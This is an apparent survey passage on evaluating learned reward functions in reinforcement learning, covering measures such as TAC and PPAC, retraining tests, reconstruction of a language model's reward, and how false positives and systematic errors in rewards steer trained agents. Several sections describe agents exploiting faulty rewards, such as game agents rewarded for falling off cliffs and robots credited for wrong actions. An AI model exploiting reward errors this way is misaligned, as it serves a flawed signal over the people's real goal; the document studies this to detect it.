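| Estimated rewards | Best-response distance | KL divergence | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5.9, 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1, 0, 0.9 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.9 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.1 |

The last estimate is nearly right, but it is the only one with a positive best-response distance, because it swaps the top two actions. The middle estimate has a best-response distance of zero even though it gets the other two actions badly wrong, and it would lead to a loss of 0.9 if the best action became unavailable. The estimate that adds 5 to everything is harmless and scores badly only on the largest difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid that problem by requiring the rewards to add up to a fixed total.

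They then show that a predictor can achieve a low best-response distance assuming only that the learner's average loss per step shrinks to zero over time. But under this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee that the average error on the stricter measures shrinks to zero, because the learner may reveal only which action is best.

The algorithm that achieves the low best-response distance simply predicts, at each step, a reward for the learner's last action and none for the others. Over $T$ steps, its total best-response distance is at most 1 plus the learner's total loss. A predictor can therefore score well on this measure by copying the learner's latest choice, without inferring why the learner made it.

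Recovering the full values requires the stronger assumption that the learner chooses actions with Boltzmann probabilities, based on value estimates that converge to the true values. The frequency of each worse action then indicates how much worse it is.

### Ranking trajectories

Ranking measures look beyond the best policy. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes a set of trajectories with the same starting state and ranks them by their return under each reward. It then calculates the Kendall correlation between the two rankings. If $P$ pairs of trajectories are in the same order under both rewards and $Q$ pairs are in opposite orders, with no ties,

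$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

The coefficient is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Because the starting state is shared, shaping can't change a ranking by discounted return.

The world with the fifth state gives a small example. There are three routes from A, and so three pairs to compare.

| Route | True cost | Cost if Y is 5 per step | Cost under L1 |
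|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Into Y | 5.5 | 46 | 5.5 |
| Into X | 10 | 10 | −8 |
| **TAC** | **1** | **0.33** | **−0.33** |

The reward that overstates the cost of Y misorders one pair of trajectories, so TAC detects an error that expected value difference missed. L1 misorders two pairs because it ranks X first. But L1 would have a TAC of 1 if no trajectory in the set entered X.

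TAC counts all pairs equally, so it can also be high when the reward is wrong about the one trajectory that matters. Suppose a learned reward ranks 500 trajectories perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. It misorders only 499 of the 124,750 pairs, so the TAC is 0.992, but an agent trained to maximise this reward may well learn to imitate the worst trajectory.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used TAC as their main measure. Their method, EARS, has a language model propose features for the reward and then learns the weights from comparisons of imagined outcomes. In one experiment, another language model made the comparisons, guided by a detailed written description of the goal. On an insulin-dosing task, the resulting reward had a TAC of 0.84, against 0.21 for a reward that a language model wrote directly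 from the same description. In a traffic task where the only goal was a high average speed, both approaches did well, scoring 0.97 and 1.00. When the goal also included safe distances between vehicles, they scored only 0.20 and 0.17.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't train agents on these rewards because their tasks are long and training is expensive. They also argue that TAC checks the order of all the trajectories, not just the highest-ranked ones. But the value of that check depends on which trajectories are in the set, and theirs came from successive versions of a policy training on the true reward. Training on the true reward doesn't encourage behaviour that only a faulty reward would favour, so the set may contain few trajectories that reveal the errors a new agent would exploit.

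Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, evaluated learned rewards both by TAC and by training new agents on them. Their method, R4, learns a reward from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and its rewards generally had a higher TAC than those of competing methods. In a study with eight people, each participant gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated robot tasks. The researchers fitted five rewards to each participant's ratings and trained a separate agent on each. Agents trained on R4's rewards learned faster and earned higher true returns than those trained on rewards from an earlier rating-based method.

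### Ranking policies without the true reward

*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ranking measure, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), that needs neither the true reward nor an agent trained on the learned one. PPAC uses pairs of trajectories in which a person or program has preferred one to the other. From these it builds a series of policies that should run from worst to best, then checks whether the learned reward ranks them in that order.

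1. Estimate $Q^E(s,a)$, the true return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert, from the preferred trajectories alone.
2. Train a policy $\pi_1$ to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Improve it in small steps by making actions with a high $Q^E$ more likely:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q^E(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

4. Keep $K$ policies from the series, spaced roughly evenly by estimated value.
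5. Run each policy from the starting state of each pair, and rank the policies by their average return under the learned reward.
6. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between this ranking and the order in which step 3 produced the policies, and average it over the starting states.

The method assumes that the preferred trajectories come from a single policy that is optimal under the true reward, and the rejected ones from a single worse policy. Wang and colleagues consider this plausible when the preferred set represents desirable behaviour. It is much less plausible when people have compared clips from many versions of an agent and the preferred clip was only the less bad of the two.

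Wang and colleagues also state that each exact update raises the policy's true value in every state. This isn't true in general, because $Q^E$ is the value of an action followed by expert behaviour, and the policy in training isn't an expert. Suppose a robot can take a safe road worth 0.5 or a narrow bridge worth 1 if it keeps its balance and −10 if it falls. An expert would take the bridge. A policy that takes it half the time and falls on 99.9% of its crossings has a value of −4.74. One update with α = 10 makes the policy slightly better at balancing but also more likely to use the bridge, and its value drops to −4.86. Later policies can therefore be worse than earlier ones, and a correct reward would score lower for ranking them correctly.

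This caused little trouble in the two tasks Wang and colleagues tried. DoorKey is a grid where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, and HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner. Wang and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version, two versions that added a bonus for an unrelated goal, and an uninformative reward (constant in DoorKey, random in HalfCheetah).

| Reward | DoorKey: PPAC | DoorKey: TAC | HalfCheetah: PPAC | HalfCheetah: TAC |
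|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.98 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Shaped | 0.98 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Small extra goal | 0.64 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Large extra goal | 0.48 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Uninformative | −0.94 | −1 | −0.93 | −1 |

If the series were perfectly ordered, the true reward would score exactly 1, apart from sampling noise. With DoorKey's five policies, a score of 0.98 is equivalent to swapping two neighbours in one ranking out of five, so the order was nearly right. Under PPAC, the shaped reward was also equivalent to the true one, but the estimated STARC distance between them in DoorKey was 1.32.

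The comparison with TAC is less convincing. Wang and colleagues computed TAC only on trajectories from two policies of clearly different quality, so any reward that separated the two groups got a perfect score. A more varied set, like the 500 trajectories of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, would have given TAC more differences to detect. Wang and colleagues also didn't report training agents on the altered rewards, so it isn't clear that agents trained on a reward with a PPAC of 0.64 would behave worse than those trained on one with 0.98.

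The constant reward contains no information about the task, but its score is far from 0, probably because better policies finish DoorKey sooner and so collect the positive constant for fewer steps. An agent trained on this reward would do best by never reaching the goal. If the constant were negative, the score would be +0.94, and an agent trained on it would hurry to the goal.

PPAC, like TAC, does not test a reward on behaviour outside its data. If the rejected trajectories in the five-state world all go into Y, the series of policies moves from Y towards B and never includes X. L1 ranks those policies correctly and has a PPAC of 1, but an agent trained on it still goes to X. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is closer to a necessary condition than a sufficient one, and that it certifies a reward only within the range of the trajectories provided.

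### Training a new agent

A retraining test trains a new policy from scratch on the frozen learned reward, then scores that policy by the true reward. It is the only one of these tests in which an optimiser can exploit errors in the learned reward, including errors that no existing data set would reveal.

Wang and colleagues object that an unstable algorithm, badly chosen settings or an unlucky random seed can make a good reward look bad. Training another agent on the true reward with the same algorithm gives a useful baseline, but the comparison can still mislead because some rewards are harder to learn from than others.

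Scoring a known good policy under the learned reward helps distinguish a bad reward from failed training. If the new agent has a lower learned return than that policy, training has failed, since a policy with a higher learned return was available. If the new agent has a higher learned return but a lower true return, the learned reward is the problem. In the four-state world, the agent trained on L1 has a learned cost of −8, lower than the expert's 1.9, but its true cost of 10 is higher than the expert's. An agent that trained on the shaped cost and got stuck in X would have a learned cost of 0, higher than the expert's −8.1, so its failure would not be evidence against the shaped cost.

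A faulty reward can also pass the test if the optimiser is too weak to find the overrated behaviour. The new agent may then do well on a reward that would mislead a stronger optimiser. The test also covers only one environment, so the rewards of ±100 for slipping left and right would pass on the original floor. Running the test in altered environments, as Levine and colleagues did with their grids, partly guards against this.

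Training new agents on a learned reward is also computationally demanding, so researchers often use less demanding tests for harder tasks. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained new agents on their learned rewards for a maze and a simulated kitchen. For two harder tasks, turning a pen with a robot hand and pushing a T-shaped block into place, they instead tested whether each reward distinguished good trajectories from bad ones and measured its correlation with the true reward on individual states and actions.

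These substitutes can give conflicting results. On the block-pushing task, the reward from one competing method had a correlation of 0.45 with the true reward but classified only 43% of trajectories correctly, which is worse than guessing. The errors at single timesteps may have been too small to lower the correlation much but all of the same sign, so that they added up over a whole trajectory.

### Why the original agent can succeed when new ones fail

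Many methods train a policy and a reward together, but that policy's success is not reliable evidence that the reward is good. In PointMaze, the policies trained alongside two adversarially learned rewards did well, while new policies trained on the same rewards failed. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* examines the same problem in rewards learned from comparisons. It uses "sampler" for the policy that trains alongside the reward and produces the clips for comparison, and "relearner" for a new policy trained on the finished reward.

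The main experiment used HalfCheetah, with a program making 2,000 comparisons according to the true reward. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparison, from 20,000 to 160,000 timesteps, or 1 million to 8 million in total over the 50 rounds. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse.

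The researchers suggest that the cause is a lack of variety in the clips. A sampler that trains for longer between rounds soon runs well, so nearly all the comparisons are between two good clips. With less training, the clips range from poor to good. The final reward from the longer training may be accurate for fast running but give little guidance to a new agent that can barely move. The sampler no longer needs that guidance because it went through the early stages with earlier versions of the reward.

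The HalfCheetah results don't show whether the best policy under these rewards is bad or merely hard to find. A second experiment removed this ambiguity by calculating the relearner's policy directly instead of training it. It used a 20 × 20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner half. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the comparisons revealed little about the outer half, where the reward network sometimes gave high values to worthless states. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return close to zero.

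Averaging five reward networks fixed this. Over 20 random seeds, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers' performance hardly changed. Each network makes different mistakes where it has no data, so averaging reduces the highest false values. If the mistakes were independent, averaging five networks would cut their typical size by a factor of about 2.2. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all five networks share, for instance because they all learned from the same misleading clips.

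In a smaller, 10 × 10 grid, the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards began to rise after the sampler had trained for 400,000 timesteps, but the relearners did no worse. The learned rewards were apparently becoming less accurate in ways that didn't affect the best route on that grid, so retraining didn't reveal the error. All these experiments used simple true rewards and synthetic judges that were either error-free or conventionally noisy, so they show that relearning can fail, but not how often it does in larger systems.

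### Reconstructing a language model's reward

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used retraining to check a reward recovered from a language model's behaviour. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with reinforcement learning on a known reward model, which served as the true reward. They tried to reconstruct that reward from the responses of the original and tuned models. For each prompt, a new network received one response from the tuned model and four from the original, and learned to give the tuned model's response the highest score.

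The reconstructed reward ranked responses much as the true reward did, with Spearman correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 across five reward models. But a reward can match well on average and still differ where it most affects training, so Beigi and colleagues tuned the original model again on the reconstructed reward, using the same algorithm and settings.

| Model | True reward | KL divergence from the tuned model | Wins against the tuned model |
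|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.15 | 0.046 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the tuned model | 3.78 | 0.044 | 38.5% |
| Retrained on the reconstructed reward | 4.41 | 0.024 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 4.52 | 0.018 | 49.6% |
| Tuned | 4.55 | 0 | 50% |

Beigi and colleagues report that retraining recovered 96 to 99% of the original gains. The averages in the table give 94%, since tuning raised the true reward by 2.40 and retraining raised it by 2.26. Dividing the final scores, 4.41 by 4.55, gives 97%, which may be where the higher figures come from. Either way, the recovery is high, and much better than imitation's 68%. The low KL divergence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original model was already close to the tuned one on that measure, and retraining only halved the distance.

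This check shows that the reconstructed reward is enough to reproduce most of the change in behaviour when training starts from the same model and uses the same settings. It is easier to pass than a test with a randomly initialised agent. The retrained model starts out producing fluent responses like those used to fit the reward, and a penalty for moving away from the original model limits how far it can shift towards responses that the reward scores wrongly. With a different starting model, a weaker penalty or longer training, the model could produce responses that the reconstructed and true rewards score differently.

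Nor does it confirm that the reconstructed reward is the one that shaped the tuned model. Under the standard form of this training, with penalty weight β, the reward

$$R(x,\tau) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(\tau\mid x)}$$

for a response τ to a prompt $x$ makes the tuned model exactly optimal. It records only how much more likely tuning made each response, and it would pass the check perfectly if training succeeded. Direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model on pairs of responses without a separate reward network, recovered even more of the gain. Beigi and colleagues say that their method needs only a reward that explains the change in behaviour faithfully. That is enough for reproducing the tuned model. Their further aim is to find and remove the parts of the reward that encourage bad habits, such as padding answers to make them longer,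 and for that it matters whether the reconstructed reward still tracks the true one after the behaviour changes.

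## Which reward errors do most damage to the trained agent?

Two learned rewards can be wrong equally often but affect training very differently. A false positive rewards bad behaviour by setting the cost too low in a bad state, as L1 does with its cost of −1 in X. A false negative fails to reward good behaviour because it sets the cost too high in a good state. Errors can also be random or systematic. With a random error, the same behaviour may get the right reward on one visit and the wrong one on the next. A systematic error recurs whenever the agent does the same thing. L1's error is systematic because it sets the cost of X too low on every visit.

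In experiments published in 2019 and 2024, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Work from 2026 suggests that the harm also depends heavily on whether an error repeats and how likely the agent is to encounter it while learning.

### Flipped rewards for a robot arm

In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) wanted to train robots from camera images, without measuring objects' true positions. Rewards computed from images contain errors, so they tested which errors an agent can tolerate. In a simple test, a simulated arm had to reach a target, and the true reward was positive within a set distance of the target and negative elsewhere. In some runs they changed negative rewards to positive with a fixed probability (false positives), and in others they changed positive rewards to negative (false negatives). The agent still learned the task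 with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose.

Lin and colleagues explain that a false positive encourages the agent to return to a state that doesn't complete the task. After a false negative, the agent can still learn from other goal states that get the correct reward.

Comparing false positives and false negatives at equal rates makes false negatives look milder than they are, because most states are not goal states. If the arm is at the target on 2% of timesteps, a false-positive rate of 10% corrupts 9.8% of all timesteps, while a false-negative rate of 10% corrupts 0.2%. The explanation also fits systematic errors better than random ones. Suppose the rewards are +1 and −1, and errors flip them independently at each timestep with probability $p$. False positives raise the average reward of a non-goal state to −1 + 2$p$,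 and false negatives lower that of a goal state to 1 − 2$p$. Either error alone leaves an average gap of 2(1 − $p$) between the two kinds of state, so reaching the target is still the best policy, and the damage comes from the difficulty of learning from noisy rewards.

Even systematic false negatives can be nearly harmless, as with the reward that Lin and colleagues went on to use. It is positive only when the camera image exactly matches the target image, so it has no false positives but misses almost every success. Training still works because the algorithm relabels past attempts, treating an image the robot did reach as if it had been the target. If the fastest route to the goal region takes $t$ steps, and moving between any two points inside it takes at most $d$, the best policy under this reward enters the region within $t + d$ steps. With $t$ = 20 and $d$ = 3, it enters by step 23,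 at most three steps later than the fastest route.

This relies on at least one goal state getting the right reward. In the four-state world, G is the only good state. If its learned cost is 1 instead of 0, both routes cost 10 and the agent has no reason to prefer the expert's.

### Rewards from vision-language models

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied systematic errors in rewards computed with a vision-language model. The model converts an agent's recent behaviour and a written instruction into two vectors, and the reward depends on how closely they point in the same direction. This score stayed high when the researchers swapped the order of two tasks, left one out, or put "do not" in front of an instruction. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for falling off cliffs.

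To compare the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues built artificial rewards from the games' internal data. One version gave the correct rewards plus a small one-off reward at places covering a chosen percentage of the map. Another removed correct rewards with the corresponding probability. The false positives lowered the agents' final scores more than the missing rewards did. As in the 2019 study, equal percentages don't mean equal numbers of errors, because a map has many more locations than subgoals.

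Another test in Montezuma's Revenge measured how often agents left through a particular door. Some agents also received a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states.

| Reward for following instructions | Exploration bonus | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% |
| Correct | No | 100% |
| None | Yes | 100% |
| Correct | Yes | 100% |
| Small rewards for near misses | Yes | 73.3% |
| Rewards for steps done out of order | Yes | 16.7% |

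In the last row, agents could collect the reward for the final instruction, walking left to the door, without first fetching the key. Completing every step still earned the largest total, so the best policy was unchanged, but agents usually failed to find it in the time allowed. Huang and colleagues argue that a false positive makes the agent seem closer to its goal than it is. The agent then spends more time where this happens and may come across more such places.

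They treat the third row as the extreme case of false negatives, since the agent gets no reward for following instructions, and conclude that false positives are worse. But the first two rows suggest that false negatives do little harm only if something else leads the agent to the goal. Without the exploration bonus, withholding the reward for following instructions cut success from 100% to 0%.

Accuracy on test data did not prevent these problems. When two reward models for the survival game Crafter accepted behaviour in testing, it fulfilled the instruction about 98% of the time. But agents trained on their rewards scored only 9.4 and 10.8, compared with 16.8 for an agent trained without them. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores to false positives on behaviour unlike the test data. The instructions may also have contributed, because they were a fixed list that didn't cover events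 such as a zombie attack. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives, because true rewards in them are extremely rare.

### A grid of error rates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained language models to write short Python programs. A verifier, which is a program that checks answers, ran three tests on each program, and the reward was the share of tests the program passed. At each step the model wrote 16 programs for the same problem, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average and lowered the probability of those below it. The researchers corrupted the test results during training, then used correct test results to score the model on 90 other problems.

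One experiment set the false-negative and false-positive rates separately. These are the best scores that an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3 8B, reached in each setting:

| False-negative rate | 5% false positives | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
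| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

The score falls from 0.892 with both rates at 5% to 0.781 with both at 50%. The grid seems to weakly support the older finding. Ten pairs of settings differ only by swapping the two rates. The setting with more false positives scored lower in six pairs, higher in three and the same in one.

But Plesner and colleagues warn that the data do not establish a general preference between the two kinds of error. Every setting used the same random seed, so there is no measure of how much scores vary by chance. A more basic problem is how the experiment produced the errors. For each group of 16 programs, it made two independent random decisions. With probability $a$, the false-negative rate, it turned every pass into a fail. With probability $b$, the false-positive rate, it turned every fail into a pass.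 There are three possible results:

| What happens to the group | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rewards stay correct | $(1-a)(1-b)$ |
| All 16 programs get the same reward | $a+b-2ab$ |
| Good and bad programs swap places | $ab$ |

When all the rewards are the same, the model has nothing to compare. Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves all three probabilities unchanged. Rates of 50% and 5% leave 47.5% of groups correct and reverse 2.5% of them, whichever rate is which. The differences between swapped settings are therefore almost certainly chance. (A fixed penalty for answers without a code block breaks the symmetry, but only by a negligible amount.)

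### Why random errors average out

The main experiment made one random decision per group: with probability $p$, it reversed every test result for all 16 programs. The false-positive and false-negative rates were then both $p$. Late in training, Qwen3 8B had these average scores over three to six runs per setting:

| Groups reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
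| Score | 0.890 | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.806 | 0.355 |

The untrained model scored 0.487, so even with 30% of groups reversed, training achieved nearly all of its usual improvement. With 20% reversed, the 95% confidence interval still includes a loss of up to 2.9 percentage points.

To see why the model tolerates so much noise, consider the quantity that decides how strongly training encourages program $i$:

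$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Reversing the tests replaces each reward $r_i$ with $1 - r_i$, which flips the sign of every $A_i$ and leaves its size alone. The average over the noise is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i'] = (1-p)A_i - pA_i = (1-2p)A_i$$

At $p$ = 0.3, the average update pushes in the same direction as it would without noise, but only 40% as strongly. Any single update has a 30% chance of pushing the wrong way. Over 100 independent updates of equal size, about 70 push the right way and 30 the wrong way, for a net gain of 40 with a standard deviation of about 9. The net gain grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. In real training, the updates vary in size and the policy changes between them, so this calculation is only a guide.

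If the verifier instead reversed the results for the same 30% of problems every time, all 100 updates on one of those problems would push the model in the wrong direction. More training would make the model worse at those problems, unless what it learned from the others outweighed the errors. Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a problem came up, and they point out that their controlled experiments don't model a verifier that consistently misjudges certain problems.

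This seriously limits how far the result applies to a learned reward. A trained reward network normally gives the same output for the same input, so its errors are systematic, and the tolerance for such errors could be far lower than 30%.

How random errors are grouped also matters. At a 10% error rate, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.891 when errors reversed the results of whole groups of programs, 0.864 when they reversed all the results of individual programs, and 0.854 when they reversed single test results. Errors in individual programs scramble the ranking within a group, while reversing the whole group preserves which programs differ. Some of these settings had only two runs, but a second model, GLM4 9B, also did best when errors affected whole groups.

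Even two methods of corrupting whole groups can produce different scores. With both error rates at 50%, the best score was 0.781 in the grid and averaged 0.599 in the main experiment. The grid's method reverses only 25% of the groups and gives equal rewards in another 50%, while the main experiment's method reverses 50%. Scores varied widely at this noise level, so chance may explain part of the gap.

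Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. Such judges are more likely to make systematic errors. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but a smaller share of the programs the 4-billion-parameter judge accepted were correct. One would expect this if false positives did the damage, but the experiment can't confirm it, because each judge had only one run and graded a different model's programs.

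### How a wrong reward can speed up training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors help. Their subject is policy gradient, the family of algorithms that repeatedly adjusts a policy in the direction that raises its average reward fastest. They analyse a single decision among several outputs, where the policy gives each output a score and turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest case, the score of output $y$ grows at the rate

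$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability and $V$ is the policy's current average reward. An output therefore gains quickly if it is better than average and already common. An excellent but rare output gains slowly.

In one of their simulations, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones each have −1. The table gives the initial growth rates under the true reward and under an altered reward that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1.

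| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Growth rate | Altered reward | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad one | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the average reward starts at 0 and the mediocre output's score grows eight times as fast as the best one's. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the best output becomes less likely at first. Once the policy chooses the mediocre output nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. Training then stalls, because the best output is only 0.2 better than average and so rare that its score hardly grows. Under the altered reward, the best output is the only one whose score rises, so the policy moves straight towards it.

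Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough. If its starting probability is $\pi_*$, training on the true reward takes time at least on the order of $\pi_*^{-14/13}$, while training on the altered reward takes time at most on the order of $\pi_*^{-1}$. Making the best output ten times rarer raises the ratio of these bounds by only about 19%. For the rewards in the table, the theorem also requires a starting probability below about one in a million, although the simulation stalls with a starting probability of 5%.

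The same reasoning lets Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect on training:

| Error | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output gets more reward than the best one | None | Harmful: the policy may learn to prefer the bad output |
| A bad output gets a middling reward | It starts out likelier than the best output | Harmful: training may stall on it |
| An output gets a wrong reward below the starting average | It isn't the best output | Usually benign: it attracts no probability |
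| A very unlikely output gets a wrong reward | Training is short enough | Benign: it barely affects the updates |
| A mediocre output gets a low reward | It starts out likelier than the best output | Can be beneficial: training doesn't stall on it |

Giving a bad output a middling reward does harm even when the learned reward still ranks the best output first. If the output rewarded 0.8 in the example had a true reward of −1, training on the 0.8 would stall at a bad output. Something similar seems to have happened to the agents in Montezuma's Revenge that kept walking to the door without the key.

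Shang and colleagues' guarantee for very unlikely outputs holds only if an output's starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. In a set-up like their simulation, that limit becomes about 22,000 times smaller for every ten training steps. This is a worst-case requirement, but a rare, overrated output could still come to dominate during long training.

Whether a mediocre output is a trap also depends on how similar it is to the best one. If the two share features, learning to produce the mediocre output also makes the best one more likely, and penalizing the mediocre one may remove a useful intermediate step. The trap is worse if the two have opposing features.

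Shang and colleagues tested the idea on the language model Qwen3-1.7B, whose answers had to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point per constraint, and the other gave a full point only for satisfying both. If the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, the half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward could teach both. If it initially met them about equally often, either reward tended to work. The pattern had exceptions, and the stricter reward could fail when the model almost never satisfied both constraints at the start.

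The theory covers how quickly a simple kind of policy improves on a single prompt with exact gradients. In the simulation, an agent that found the best output immediately would gain nothing from the error.

### Five errors with the same fraction

Suppose X in the four-state world is replaced by 100 absorbing states, each with a true cost of 1, and the agent can choose which one to enter from A. A researcher samples timesteps evenly across these states. Each of the learned costs below is wrong on 1% of the sampled timesteps, at any tolerance below 0.5. The expert's route has a learned cost of 1.9 throughout, and regret is calculated for an agent that minimizes the average learned cost.

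| Error | Cheapest learned cost of entering X | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| One state always costs 3 | 10 | 0 |
| One state always costs 0.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Every state costs −1 on a random 1% of timesteps | 9.82 | 0 |
| One state always costs −1, but attempts to enter it lead to another X state 99% of the time | 9.82 | 0 |
| One state always costs −1, and the agent can enter it at will | −8 | 8.1 |

The random errors in the third row would have to affect more than 45% of timesteps before entering X looked better than the expert's route. The systematic error in the last row can have the same effect by changing the reward in only one state. An engineer who knows only that the learned reward is wrong on 1% of timesteps can't tell which row describes it. They also need to know the sign and size of the errors, whether they repeat, and how easily the agent can reach the states where they occur.

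## Does a more accurate reward produce a better agent in practice?

A much more accurate reward usually trains a better agent. Among rewards that are all fairly good, accuracy on stored data predicts the agent's performance poorly, and sometimes the less accurate reward trains the better agent. Researchers in robotics and language modelling have tested this by measuring the accuracy of several rewards on stored data, training an agent with each, and comparing the results.

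### Progress scores for robots

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model as a reward. The model takes a video of a robot's attempt and the instruction, and outputs a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task complete). The paper measures accuracy by mean absolute error over whole episodes, so an error of 1 means the score is one level off on average.

One experiment in Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, compared several versions of one reward model saved at different stages of its training, along with the untrained original. It measured each version's accuracy on held-out episodes, then used that version to fine-tune an existing robot policy by reinforcement learning on three tasks. The correlation between accuracy and the agent's success was 0.83. However, the versions ranged from untrained to fully trained, and most came from a single model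 that probably kept making the same kinds of mistake. The correlation is therefore good evidence that a trained reward beats an untrained one, but weaker evidence that the more accurate of two well-trained rewards from different sources would produce a better agent.

Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on two tasks. They compared their reward model, RoboReward 8B, with Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and with a person who judged each attempt. They measured the benchmark error on 2,831 real-robot videos with human-checked scores.

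| Reward | Benchmark error | Toy moved onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | – | 75% | 90% |

On both tasks, the agent trained with the more accurate model did better. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, enough to distinguish 10% from 50% but not 50% from 75%. The trials also don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

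A low average error can hide large errors on particular robots. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, but on videos of one two-armed robot it was off by 1.39 levels. The measured error also depends on the choice of test videos. Most public robot videos show successes, so Lee and colleagues made artificial failures by pairing successful videos with the wrong instruction or cutting them short. They also trained a smaller model without these failures. Its error on test videos from a single robot platform was 0.797, about the same as the 0.806 of the model trained with them, but over the whole benchmark its error was 1.45, compared with 0.845.

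### False successes during training

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) counted reward errors while an agent was learning. Their reward model, Robometer, predicts progress and success at every frame and is trained partly by judging which of two videos shows the better attempt. They compared it with RoboReward 4B, the smaller RoboReward model, on a robot arm that had to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table. The reward model decided when the robot had succeeded, which ended the episode.

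| Reward | Correct declarations of success | False declarations | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | 6 | 45 | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |

RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, and 88% of its success labels were wrong. The agent trained on its rewards still improved a lot from the starting policy's 20% success rate.

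On a second task, where the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid, training with RoboReward left the success rate at 20%, while training with Robometer raised it to 70%. The starting policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often scored this as a success and let the robot move on to the lid. The agent encountered these false positives constantly because they rewarded a mistake it was already likely to make.

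Each reward model judged a different agent, so the counts of correct and false declarations depend on the agent as well as on the reward model's accuracy. An agent that improves gives its reward model more real successes to detect. RoboReward was also at a disadvantage because its designers trained it to score finished episodes, but here it had to score unfinished ones.

Liang and colleagues used stored videos from new scenes to check whether each reward ranked successful attempts above partial and failed ones. Robometer's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.64 with the correct order, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B. The 8B model has a clearly lower mean absolute error than the 4B model on its own benchmark, but it was no better at ranking these attempts.

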